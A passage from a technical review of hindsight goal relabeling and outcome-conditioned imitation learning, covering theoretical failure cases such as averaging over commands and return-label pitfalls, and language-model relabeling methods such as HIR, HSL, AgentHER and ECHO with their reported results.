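which is smallest when the recorded actions are as probable as possible under their new labels. The improved policy then collects more runs, and the cycle repeats. The formula contains no reward, and the commanded goal has dropped out of it too.

Treating every run as a demonstration is reasonable if success means being at the goal when time runs out, as Ghosh and colleagues define it. They note that it would not be reasonable if the aim were to arrive quickly, since a run that wandered for 40 steps and ended at the door is a poor example of how to get there fast.

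The label can also be an amount of reward. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned upside-down reinforcement learning into a working algorithm, in which each command specifies a total reward and the number of steps within which to earn it. In a toy environment from the paper, the command "1 point in one step" calls for one action, and "1 point in two steps" calls for a different first action, which earns 2 points before the next step loses 1. As the agent acts, the program updates the command by subtracting the reward received and the steps used.

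An agent trained this way learns to obey commands, including commands to do badly, so something has to steer it toward high returns. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the best episodes in the replay buffer. For new attempts, they command returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The agent may then stop obeying commands for low returns. They acknowledge that the method does not formally maximize expected return, and that their way of choosing commands assumes past returns can be repeated, which is false in some highly random environments.

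In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) group upside-down reinforcement learning with several related methods that use returns as labels. The best known is the Decision Transformer, a network that reads the whole history of the episode and is usually trained once on a fixed dataset.

### An average, reweighted by the outcome

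It's possible to work out exactly what these methods learn. For a given state and label, the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the proportions of the actions in the data with that label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the new policy is therefore $P(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that outcome $g$ followed. Bayes' rule turns this around:

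$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}\;\beta(a \mid s), \qquad \beta(a \mid s) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $\beta$ is how often the agent took each action in state $s$, averaged over all commands $c$. The weight $p(c \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ that happened under command $c$. The learned policy is $\beta$ reweighted by how likely each action was to lead to the outcome.

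Eysenbach and colleagues read the formula as two steps. An averaging step blends the old policies for all the commands into a single policy that ignores the command. An improvement step then raises the probability of actions that tend to produce $g$ and lowers the rest. They prove that the new policy is at least as good at $g$ as the averaged policy. But it may still be worse than the *old policy under command* $g$, which is the comparison a developer cares about, because the averaging step may lose more performance than the improvement step recovers.

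They prove three negative results by counterexample:

- The learned policy can fall short of the best one.
- It can be worse than the policy that collected the data.
- Repeating the procedure can lower the success rate on a task with every round.

In the counterexample with the 13% loss, averaging fills half of each task's data with actions meant for the other task. Reweighting by reward removes only some of these actions, because an action meant for one task still receives a small reward on the other.

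### Two actions, two outcomes

A smaller example shows all three results. Action A produces outcome 1 with probability 0.9 and outcome 2 otherwise. Action B produces outcome 2 with probability 0.6 and outcome 1 otherwise. People ask for each outcome equally often. The agent starts with the best possible policy, which is to take A when asked for outcome 1 and B when asked for outcome 2. It succeeds 90% of the time when asked for outcome 1 and 60% of the time when asked for outcome 2.

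On average, half of the attempts use A and half use B. Outcome 1 follows A in 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all attempts and follows B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so A accounts for 0.45/0.65, or 69%, of the records labelled "outcome 1". When asked for outcome 1, the retrained policy takes A 69% of the time, and its success rate is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4, about 0.75. The same calculation for outcome 2 gives 0.53. Further rounds, each with fresh data from the latest policy, give the following results.

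| Round | How often it takes A when asked for outcome 1 | Success at outcome 1 | How often it takes A when asked for outcome 2 | Success at outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

In the limit, the agent takes the wrong action almost two-thirds of the time when someone asks for outcome 1.

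The formula uses only the old policy's average over the commands. An agent that picks A or B by coin flip under both commands has the same average as the perfect agent, so one round of training gives it the same new policy. This is an improvement for the coin-flipping agent, whose success rates were 0.65 and 0.35. I think this explains much of the method's good reputation, because most experiments start from an untrained network, for which the first round is nearly all improvement.

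The success rates for both outcomes reach the same limit, 0.58, because of how the update changes the average behaviour. In a one-step problem like this, that update is the same as a standard statistical procedure for fitting the proportions of a mixture. It never moves the overall frequency of the outcomes further from the frequency of the commands, as measured by the likelihood of the commands. People ask for outcome 1 half the time, so the process stops here when outcome 1 happens half the time, which requires the two success rates to be equal. Repeated rounds therefore optimize how well the outcomes match the commands *in total*, which is a much weaker aim than producing the right outcome for each command.

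The mix of commands therefore affects what the agent learns to do under each one. If people ask for outcome 1 in 95% of attempts, a single round cuts success at outcome 2 from 0.60 to 0.22. In the limit, the agent takes A whatever command it receives, and success at outcome 2 is 0.10.

Eysenbach and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a two-dimensional navigation task where the agent was sent to a blue goal nine times as often as to an orange one. Through copying, the agent learned a near-optimal route to the blue goal but not to the orange one, because the average behaviour was biased toward the blue goal.

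HER's agent picks the action with the highest score, so errors that leave the scores in the right order don't change its choice. Copying instead reproduces the proportions of actions in the relabeled data, so any wrong action with some chance of producing the right outcome still gets some probability.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, prove that this failure is common. If, with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either, the policies cannot converge to an optimal one. Reweighting can shrink the share of a wrong action only by a limited factor, because that action sometimes works. The policy can therefore be nearly perfect at one goal only if the average behaviour already consists almost entirely of the best actions for that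 goal. This can't be true for both goals, because they have no best action in common.

Their demonstration is a symmetric version of the two-button machine with adjustable reliability. When each button works 60% of the time, one round lowers an optimal policy's success rate from 60% to 52%, where it stays. "Diverge" in the title means that the policy moves away from the optimum, not that it never settles.

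### Asking for a high return

Return labels add a further problem, because the person giving the command has to choose a number. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with one-step examples. Suppose one action always gives 0.9 points, and another gives 1 point with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. An agent trained on both and commanded to get 1 point always picks the second action, since no record of the first has the label "1". It averages 0.1 points instead of 0.9. The agent has followed the command, in the sense that it took the only action that could have produced exactly 1 point.

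A command for 0.9 would fix that case, but in another example no command helps. Each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The good action gives 1 point 90% of the time and the bad action 10% of the time, but the agent that collected the data took the bad action nine times out of ten, so each action accounts for half of the successes. When commanded to earn 1 point, the trained agent takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

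They also prove a guarantee for return labels. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of episodes, from any starting state, that earned the commanded return. If the command is kept up to date as rewards come in, the average return falls short of the command by at most

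$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With no randomness the shortfall is zero, but the guarantee weakens quickly as randomness increases. For episodes of ten steps, with a 1% chance of a departure and a tenth of episodes at the commanded return, the bound on the shortfall is 12, which is more than the largest possible return of 10. Real performance may be far better, although the one-step examples show that the shortfall can depend on $\epsilon/\alpha$.

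Even without randomness, $\alpha$ can be a serious obstacle. In one deterministic example from the same paper, an early choice leads to a good branch or a poor one, and the agent that collected the data acted well more often in the poor branch. A total of 3 points has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 after the good choice and 1 in 64 after the poor one, so a command for 3 points mostly leads to the poor branch. Only a command for more than $H/2$ points reliably leads to the good branch, and such totals occur in fewer than one episode in $10^{H/2}$. For $H = 20$ steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion.

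This happens because copying learns from whole runs. A method that estimates values can pass credit between runs at a state they share, so it needs only good examples of the separate steps. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) gives an example, with goals instead of returns, in which the right first step appears only in a run that ended somewhere other than the goal. The trained policy therefore associates that step with the other destination and goes the wrong way, even though a second recorded run shows the rest of the route to the goal.

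### Where averaging does no harm

Outcome-conditioned imitation still often works well. Eysenbach and colleagues compared GCSL with a corrected version that removes the averaging step on the GCSL paper's five simulated tasks, which include pushing an object and opening a door. The median gain from the correction was 3%, which they call negligible. The gain rose to a median of 149% when they skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the commanded goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are accidentally easy because their actions and goals are spread so evenly.

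Averaging has no effect when the agent visits different states under different commands. If it only enters the kitchen when told to fetch a cup, its average behaviour in the kitchen is its cup-fetching behaviour. Averaging can help when several commands require similar actions, because pooling the data gives a less noisy estimate. It hurts when commands require different actions in the same states. The one-step examples above are the worst case because they have only one state.

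It also does no lasting harm in a deterministic environment if success means reaching the goal by the deadline. In that case, an action that can't lead to the goal in time never appears under that goal's label, so its weight in the improvement step is zero, whatever average it is multiplied by. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in this setting the best policy for the loss is also the best policy for the task, as long as the agent that collects the data tries every action.

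They also show, without assuming a deterministic environment, that GCSL maximizes a lower bound on the true success rate. But a policy can raise this bound while its true success rate falls, if the gap between the two is large enough. According to their analysis, relabeling does not loosen the bound if no run needs relabeling, or if the relabeled runs are distributed like those that met their commands. Neither condition holds in the two-action example.

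In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study how randomness in the environment affects the success rate, assuming finite environments and unlimited data. In a deterministic environment, the policy is optimal after the first round if the starting policy gives every action some probability. They also prove that, after any fixed number of rounds, the success rate changes continuously as a little randomness is added, so it remains nearly optimal in a nearly deterministic environment.

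The policy itself may jump, though. Where two actions are equally good, a tiny amount of noise can decide how the agent divides its choices between them from the second round on. This doesn't affect success, but a developer comparing two trained agents could find that they behave quite differently for no important reason. Away from the deterministic case, the success rate can jump too. The paper constructs an environment with some randomness where an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities produces a sizable change in success after two rounds. These jumps arise where some transitions have a probability of exactly zero. If every transition is possible, both the policy and its success rate are continuous, though the policy may still perform poorly.

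The results are less complete when the rounds continue forever. Štrupl and colleagues prove near-optimality in nearly deterministic environments for two special cases: when episodes can begin in every relevant combination of state and command, and when each such combination has only one best action. They get a general result by mixing a small amount of random action into the policy after each round, but this randomness keeps the policy from ever being fully optimal. It remains open whether the unmodified method is safe in general.

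These theorems support using the method for a robot arm with accurate motors, where the same movement nearly always has the same effect. They offer much less support when the outcome depends on people or on anything else the agent can't see.

### One command at a time

Averaging matters only when people give at least two different commands. If they ask for the same outcome in every attempt, the average behaviour is the policy for that outcome, so only the improvement step changes what the agent does. In the two-action example, if people always ask for outcome 1, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. An agent that starts by choosing A half the time chooses it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 92% after three, approaching 100%.

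Eysenbach and colleagues use this to connect outcome-conditioned imitation with an older family of algorithms, policy search by expectation maximization (EM). EM policy search also copies the agent's own actions, but weights each by the reward that followed. Relabeling can do the same if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each state is labeled "good" with probability equal to its reward, and "bad" otherwise. Actions then appear under "good" in proportion to their weight in EM policy search. If the agent always acts under the command "good", the two methods are identical, so the proof that EM policy search improves the policy applies to both. Štrupl and colleagues trace EM policy search to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1997 work on one-step problems. One standard version, reward-weighted regression, was not proved to converge to the best policy until 2022.

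A single reward-maximizing command is safe because of how the agent collects its data. The loss and the relabeling are the same as before. A developer who wants only one outcome can alternate between training on all the labels and collecting new data under that one command. With exact updates, this converges to the best policy for that command.

The same reasoning helps explain the buffer of best episodes in upside-down reinforcement learning. Štrupl and colleagues consider a task where the only returns are 0 and 1 and every label covers the rest of the episode. As the buffer fills with episodes in which the agent was commanded to earn 1 and did so, the method turns into reward-weighted regression. But favouring the best episodes can also do harm. If high returns are rare even with the best play, and attempts at them often end in disaster, an agent repeatedly commanded to earn them may never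 learn to earn a moderate return reliably.

Most goal-reaching agents have to serve many commands. One option is to train only on attempts that met their own command, which also gives reward-weighted regression, at the cost of throwing away the failures that made relabeling attractive. Eysenbach and colleagues instead keep the relabeled data and undo the averaging. Alongside the usual policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, their normalized method trains a second network, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, to imitate the average behaviour without seeing any command. The new policy is

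$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g).$$

By Bayes' formula, the ratio is proportional to the chance that the action leads to $g$, so the method applies the improvement step directly to the old policy for $g$. In the two-action example, a perfect policy stays perfect, and a policy that starts by choosing uniformly at random gets better at reaching both outcomes with every round.

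In longer tasks, dividing by the average isn't enough for a proof, because the ratio measures the chance of reaching $g$ if the agent later acts as it did in the data, when it was often following some other command. The provable version therefore uses a run for a new goal only if the old policy would have been equally likely, within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$, to produce it under that goal's command. It also assumes finitely many states, actions and tasks, and perfect fitting in every round. The final policy is then within $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 4,900, so a useful guarantee needs a tiny $\epsilon$, which would rule out most relabeled runs. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped this filter in their experiments, so the proof does not cover the version that produced the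 gains of 149% and 62%.

Other fixes restore the failures that relabeling removes. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* adds a negative signal to GCSL, based on the mismatch between the commanded goal and the result. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested labeling some outcomes as failures at every task. This helped when data were plentiful, because it removes some of the bias, but hurt when data were scarce, because it leaves fewer successes to learn from.

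Language models can also be trained to copy actions under outcome labels. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write a short review of each answer from a seven-billion-parameter model. They then put the review before the question and trained the larger model to reproduce the answer. At test time, the user supplies the review they would like the answer to get. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such methods as goal relabeling with feedback as the goal, and the same Bayes formula applies to them.

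The model learned to follow these labels. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy was 68.5% with a glowing review in front of the question and 17.1% with a scathing one, compared with 63.8% before training. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the first stage of training raised average accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.8%. Luo and colleagues then ran more rounds in which they commanded only positive reviews, collected new answers and labeled them with new reviews. Average accuracy rose to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO with scores from the same reviewer (38.4%). These rounds are close to the single-command case, because nearly every command is for a good answer.

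But many of the positive reviews also praised the answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues kept the comments about length, the answers got shorter over the rounds and training became unstable. They suspect a feedback loop in which short answers earn praise for brevity, and training under that praise makes the next answers shorter. When they removed the comments, the answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. The Bayes formula fits this account. Under a command for a "concise and correct" answer, each round favours whatever makes that review more likely, which can mean shorter answers because an answer is easier to shorten than to correct.

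## Rewriting instructions to fit what a language model did

A developer who wants to relabel a language model's attempts but has no ready-made test of success needs another way to write new instructions and decide whether the attempts satisfy them. The earliest method avoided this problem by allowing only two instructions. Current methods mostly use another language model to do this, so that model's mistakes become part of the training data.

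### Two instructions, "correct" and "wrong"

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR). HIR treats the instruction as the goal, the question and the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Under this framing, an ordinary language model is already a goal-conditioned policy.

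Training alternates between sampling and relabeling. The model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A script then checks each answer against an answer key and, if the answer is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model trains on all the resulting instruction-answer pairs by supervised fine-tuning.

HIR therefore labels each attempt only by whether the answer was right, and doesn't look for a different task that a failed attempt accomplished. The model always samples under the "correct" instruction, so this is the single-command case, in which averaging over commands does no harm. But copying wrong answers under the "wrong" instruction doesn't directly teach the model what to do under the "correct" one. Any benefit must come from parameters the two instructions share or from the rest of the training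 loss.

In an addition called sub-output relabeling, the program cuts an answer at a random point, treats the first part as given, and chooses the instruction based on how the rest scores. The model then learns to produce the rest. This gives it feedback on parts of an answer, much as HER relabels individual steps of an episode.

Another addition is a contrastive loss, meant to stop the model from giving the same output whatever the instruction. For a batch of records, each with a question $q_i$, an instruction $p_i$ and an output $o_i$, it is

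$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}.$$

The loss is small when each output is much more likely under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch. In a batch of two, an output with probability 0.2 under both records contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. If its probability under the other record falls to 0.02, it contributes 0.10. However, the other record usually has a different question too, so a model can lower this loss by using the question and ignoring the instruction.

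Zhang and colleagues tested HIR with components removed on three tasks. On a logic puzzle with three objects, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 75.0% without sub-output relabeling, and to 23.3% without label smoothing, a general technique that discourages overconfident predictions. They did not test HIR without the contrastive loss, so the contribution of that loss is unknown.

The main experiment used FLAN-T5-large, a small language model, on 12 tasks from the BigBench collection, such as working out dates and keeping track of objects that people swap. It compared HIR with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with final-answer RL, which trains only on the correct answers. Accuracy averaged over the tasks was 67.7% for HIR, 56.2% for final-answer RL and 34.7% for PPO. The paper reports that HIR beat PPO by 11.2% and final-answer RL by 32.6%, but its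 own results show that the larger margin was over PPO. Both margins are in percentage points.

Both margins are less informative than they look. Two of the object-tracking tasks account for more than half of the lead over final-answer RL. The PPO baseline was weak. Its settings let only two of the network's layers change, and it scored below the untrained model on two tasks. When Xu and colleagues adapted HIR to simulated robot tasks, it succeeded in only 1.5% of attempts after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

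### Language models that write the new goal

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for tasks that the agent accomplished without being asked. Their method, hindsight supervised learning (HSL), uses a 70-billion-parameter relabeler to help train a one-billion-parameter agent. The main test is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The relabeler reads a whole run, tracks where the agent is and what it is carrying, and lists every goal the agent achieved, using six templates such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". It relabels successful runs too, because an agent may complete other chores on the way. HSL doesn't check the labels further, but it also keeps training the agent on correct demonstrations of the commanded tasks, which carry 70% of the weight in the loss.

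In rooms the agent had not seen before, HSL raised its success rate from 75.9% to 96.3%, averaged over three training runs. The gains were smaller in a crafting game (70.0% to 75.1%) and on a simulated shopping site, where the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues expected smaller gains there because both environments have a narrower range of goals, and a shopping run can achieve only one goal.

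When the relabeler itself acted in the unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded only 20.9% of the time. But when the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand, 180 were correct. This supports the assumption behind all these methods that recognizing what happened is easier than making it happen.

*AgentHER* relabels failed runs on simulated websites (the WebArena benchmark) and on tasks that require calling online services (ToolBench). An older model, GPT-3.5, produces the runs. GPT-4o-mini extracts what each run accomplished and writes a request that the run would satisfy, and a model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, acts as the second judge. Both judges normally must approve the request, but if none passes in three tries, the procedure can fall back on one that GPT-4o-mini rated slightly below the threshold, without consulting the second judge. Relabeling 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

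Training with rewritten instructions raised success by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench across four models, compared with training on successful runs alone. On WebArena, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 17.8% to 26.5%. With randomly assigned instructions, it still reached 20.4%, so about 30% of its gain doesn't depend on accurate relabeling, perhaps because any extra runs teach the model how to operate a website.

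Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, uses reinforcement learning instead of copying. It relabels a group of robot attempts only if their average reward is below 0.8. On a set of simulated tasks with altered instructions, it took 6 training steps to match plain GRPO's best performance, which GRPO needed about 30 to reach. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring the attempts against the original instruction, and assigning random rewards didn't help much, so the gain depends on pairing a new instruction with rewards that fit it. The result on a physical arm is less certain because it comes from one training run per method.

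Some methods don't change the network's weights. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, which stores its results as notes in the agent's prompt. After each attempt, GPT-4o summarizes what happened, lists other goals the agent could have reached, and writes a plan for each. In one case the agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star, so ECHO wrote a plan for fetching the star. This goes further than relabeling because the agent had not fetched the star, so ECHO had to produce new steps as well as a new goal.

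In a grid of four rooms where the agent had to fetch objects, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than an agent without memory received, and 42% higher than the next-best method's. When the agent had to question simulated colleagues, a simpler method in which it writes general advice to itself was 4.6% more accurate than ECHO. ECHO still beat the agent without memory on this task, and needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question.

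Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, also keep what the agent learns in readable documents. They have a language model write a new task for a failed attempt, then run the agent again on that task. Roughly half of the failed attempts become successes this way.

| Method | Who writes the new goal | Check on the new goal | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
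| HIR (Zhang and colleagues) | A script with two instructions | Answer key | Weights, by copying |
| HSL (Li and colleagues) | A larger language model | None | Weights, by copying |
| *AgentHER* | GPT-4o-mini | A second model, with an exception | Weights, by copying and preference training |
| Learning from Hindsight (Xu and colleagues) | A vision-language model | The same model scores every attempt in the group | Weights, by reinforcement learning |
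| ECHO (Hu and colleagues) | The agent's own model | None before storage | Notes in the prompt |
| BREW (Kirtania and colleagues) | A language model | The agent attempts the new task | A library of documents |

### Wrong descriptions and lucky accidents

A relabeled record is true by construction when the goal is computable, but a language model can write a false label. HSL gives the example of "put a cool tomato in fridge", a label for a run in which the agent had cooled a tomato but never put it in the fridge. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot had been told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the relabeler wrote that it should pour the bottle's contents into the bowl, which they count as a hallucination. A policy that trains on such records learns to treat an unfinished or imaginary task as complete.

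A less obvious error appears in an example that *AgentHER* presents as a good relabeling. A user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, found that 8 were recent, and reported 8 open issues with none out of date. The new instruction was to list all the open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the retrieved data contained the 11 issues. But the agent's final answer doesn't list them, and it still addresses the original request.

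A language agent's record includes its written reasoning and final answer, and either can refer to the goal it had at the time. *AgentHER* changes the instruction but leaves the run as it was, so a relabeled example can teach a model to answer one request while reasoning about another. This kind of error doesn't arise with HER on a robot arm, where the movements are the only part of the record that the goal affects.

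More constrained prompts prevent some errors. Xu and colleagues give their relabeler a list of the objects in the scene and tell it to look for evidence of contact, such as an object that tilts when the gripper touches it. The gains shrank when they removed the object list, the option to reject a video with no meaningful behaviour, or the option to give unclear attempts a middle score. A relabeler with 30 billion parameters kept most of the benefit of one with 235 billion, so on these tasks the constraints may matter more than the relabeler's size.

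Adding a different model as a second judge also reduces labeling errors. In *AgentHER*, human raters found 5.9% of the accepted WebArena labels invalid when GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and 2.9% when Qwen2.5-72B had to agree. Using Qwen2.5-72B for both roles gave 4.4%. Without a confidence threshold, 15.0% of the labels were invalid and the seven-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. The filter also discards many valid labels, since the raters judged more than a third of the rejected ones valid.

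These checks test whether the description is accurate, not whether the behaviour would work again. Suppose a robot makes the same clumsy movement in eight attempts and in one of them happens to knock a cup into the sink. "Put the cup in the sink" describes that attempt accurately, but a method that copies the attempt treats the movement as a perfect demonstration, although it works one time in eight. HER has the same survivorship problem in environments with randomness.

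Scoring the whole group against the new instruction reduces the problem. The successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the average is 1/8. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of +7/8, and each of the others has −1/8. These add up to zero, so a movement that all eight attempts share gets essentially no credit. Xu and colleagues introduced group scoring because GRPO needs comparable rewards, but it also includes the failures that copying leaves out. The remedy is only partial, because if the successful attempt also contained an irrelevant movement that the others lacked, that movement would get credit too.

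Kirtania and colleagues' test is more direct, because an accidental result usually won't happen again. About half of the rewritten tasks fail it, although some may fail because the description is bad or because the agent takes a different approach the second time. The test requires another full attempt, and a way to grade it, for every new goal.

### Many true instructions for one run

If an agent rinses a cup and puts it in a cupboard, "put away a cup", "move a cup" and "use a tap" could all be truthful labels for the run. HER also has to choose among goals, but its goals have a fixed format and come from a known rule. With language, the relabeler decides how specific the new instruction is and which parts of the run it mentions.

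*AgentHER*'s examples show how this choice can make the tasks easier. One user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The agent found a well-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, plus its rating and opening hours, and it omits the star and the late opening. The relabeler is instructed to match the complexity of the original request, but a truthful relabeling has to drop the condition that the agent failed to meet. A large collection of such examples could contain few requests with hard-to-meet conditions.

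*AgentHER* argues instead that relabeling broadens the training data, because the new goals cover 14 of 18 clusters of task types, while the successful runs cover 11. But this compares 2,144 relabeled goals with 500 original ones, and a larger sample should cover more clusters anyway. Counting clusters also doesn't measure whether the tasks within each one have become easier.

Li and colleagues measured the mix of tasks more directly, using an agent trained with only 800 correct demonstrations. The most common relabeled goal was to put one object somewhere, and the agent succeeded at this every time. Tasks that required putting away two objects were about half as common, although the two types were about equally common in the original demonstrations. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent rarely does this by chance. The agent succeeded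 at 54.85% of these tasks, its lowest rate for any type.

To counter this, HSL samples some relabeled runs more often than others. If a run has $T$ actions and the relabeler marks $n$ of them as relevant to the new goal, its weight is

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n.$$

The factor $n$ gives more weight to long tasks, on the assumption that they are harder, and the fraction gives more weight to efficient runs. A three-step run with no wasted actions gets a weight of 3. A ten-step run with eight relevant actions gets 6.7, but a 30-step run with the same eight actions gets 2.8. With 1,600 demonstrations, reweighting raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 88.1% to 96.3%. But reweighting can't add tasks that the agent never completes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mix still doesn't match the original one.

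HSL also benefits from having more goals per run. When Li and colleagues relabeled only failed runs, and only with the last goal achieved, success in unfamiliar rooms was 70.2% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 78.4% without any relabeling. They explain that a better agent fails less often, which leaves fewer runs to relabel. That explains why relabeling didn't help, but it doesn't obviously explain why success fell.

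Some truthful labels describe undesirable behavior. For example, an agent that deletes a folder while trying to rename it has correctly demonstrated "delete this folder". Li and colleagues note that current benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, whereas real unintended goals may be of little use or even malicious. They suggest scoring each new goal by its usefulness to the user and filtering out harmful ones, but leave both to future work.

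### Steps chosen for a different goal

Even an accurate and useful instruction may be paired with a poor demonstration. An agent looking for a mug may open four cupboards before it happens to put a plate in the sink. If "put a plate in the sink" becomes the new instruction, copying the whole run teaches the agent to open cupboards first.

HSL handles irrelevant actions by masking them. The relabeler marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and the training loss skips the irrelevant ones. They stay in the history that the agent reads, but it doesn't learn to produce them. With 800 demonstrations, success in unfamiliar rooms was 83.6% with masking, 58.2% without it, and 55.2% with no relabeled data, so almost all the benefit of relabeling depended on masking. Masking mattered less with more demonstrations, probably because a better agent takes fewer irrelevant actions.

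Masking doesn't help when an action is relevant but inefficient. Li and colleagues give the example of buying several items one at a time instead of putting them all in a cart and paying once. Every purchase contributes to the goal, so the mask keeps them all.

They also prove an upper bound on the average difference between the trained agent's choices and an expert's. One term in the bound is $2(T-1)\,\delta$, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps and $\delta$ is the average difference between the expert's choices and those in the relabeled runs. Masking should make $\delta$ smaller, which is a reason to use it. But the bound guarantees little. ALFWorld runs can last 40 steps, which makes the multiplier 78, so a $\delta$ of only 0.013 puts this term alone above 1, the largest possible difference.

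Reinforcement learning needs a different correction. Xu and colleagues' robot chose its movements under one instruction but is updated under another, so the algorithm weights each movement by the current policy's probability of making it under the new instruction, divided by the old policy's probability of making it under the original one. The exact correction also multiplies this ratio by the ratios for all earlier steps. Over a long run, the product becomes too small to be useful. For example, a ratio of 0.9 at each of 250 steps gives about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. In their data the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and training with the exact correction did worse than plain GRPO.

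They therefore use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This is biased because it does not account for the different situations a robot following the new instruction would probably have reached. The bias is small if the two instructions require similar movements, but may be larger when the robot did something quite unlike what it was told to do.

A relabeled example marks the run as right for the new instruction, but not as wrong for the old one. To address this, *AgentHER* follows supervised training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected example. The two examples are usually different answers to the same prompt, but *AgentHER* uses the same run under two instructions, preferring the new instruction and rejecting the original. Leaving this stage out lowered success from 26.5% to 24.0%. A drawback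 is that this stage penalizes the whole run under the old instruction, including any good steps. In the issue-tracking example, opening the list of issues was the right first step for either request.

ECHO replaces the wasteful steps, which is risky because the resulting plan is partly invented. Hu and colleagues gave 40 of these plans to the agent, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained a step that couldn't be carried out. If two plans lead to the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one, so a short but wrong plan could prevent it from keeping a longer correct one, though Hu and colleagues say this is very rare.

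### Success on commands is not a test of goals

Nearly all of these results are success rates on tasks the model was told to do. None of the six papers measured whether relabeling changed what a model pursues when two goals conflict, or what it does when no one gives it a goal. Higher success rates are good evidence that the model still pursues the intended objective on those tasks, but they can't show whether training also gave it a tendency to pursue the relabeled goals in other situations.

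Xu and colleagues come closest to testing whether practice at relabeled tasks creates a strong new default. Before training, their simulated robot often went for a mug when told to close a microwave, and the relabeled instructions included putting the mug inside. Such a default might have kept the robot reaching for the mug. By the end of training, the rate at which it went for the mug when told to close the microwave had fallen to 0%, and its success at closing the microwave had risen to 94%.

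This is weak evidence against a new default in one task. A robot that closes the microwave 94% of the time can go after the mug instead in at most 6% of attempts. The robot also received a reward for the commanded task throughout training. A more informative test would give it an unfamiliar or vague instruction with both the mug and the microwave in reach.

In a second experiment, they shuffled the relabeled instructions among groups of attempts without changing the attempts or rewards. Success at closing the microwave fell from 94% to 0%. So the benefit requires instructions that match the behaviour, which suggests that the network learns what to do given an instruction, not just which movements earn rewards. The experiment still doesn't show what the network would do without an instruction.

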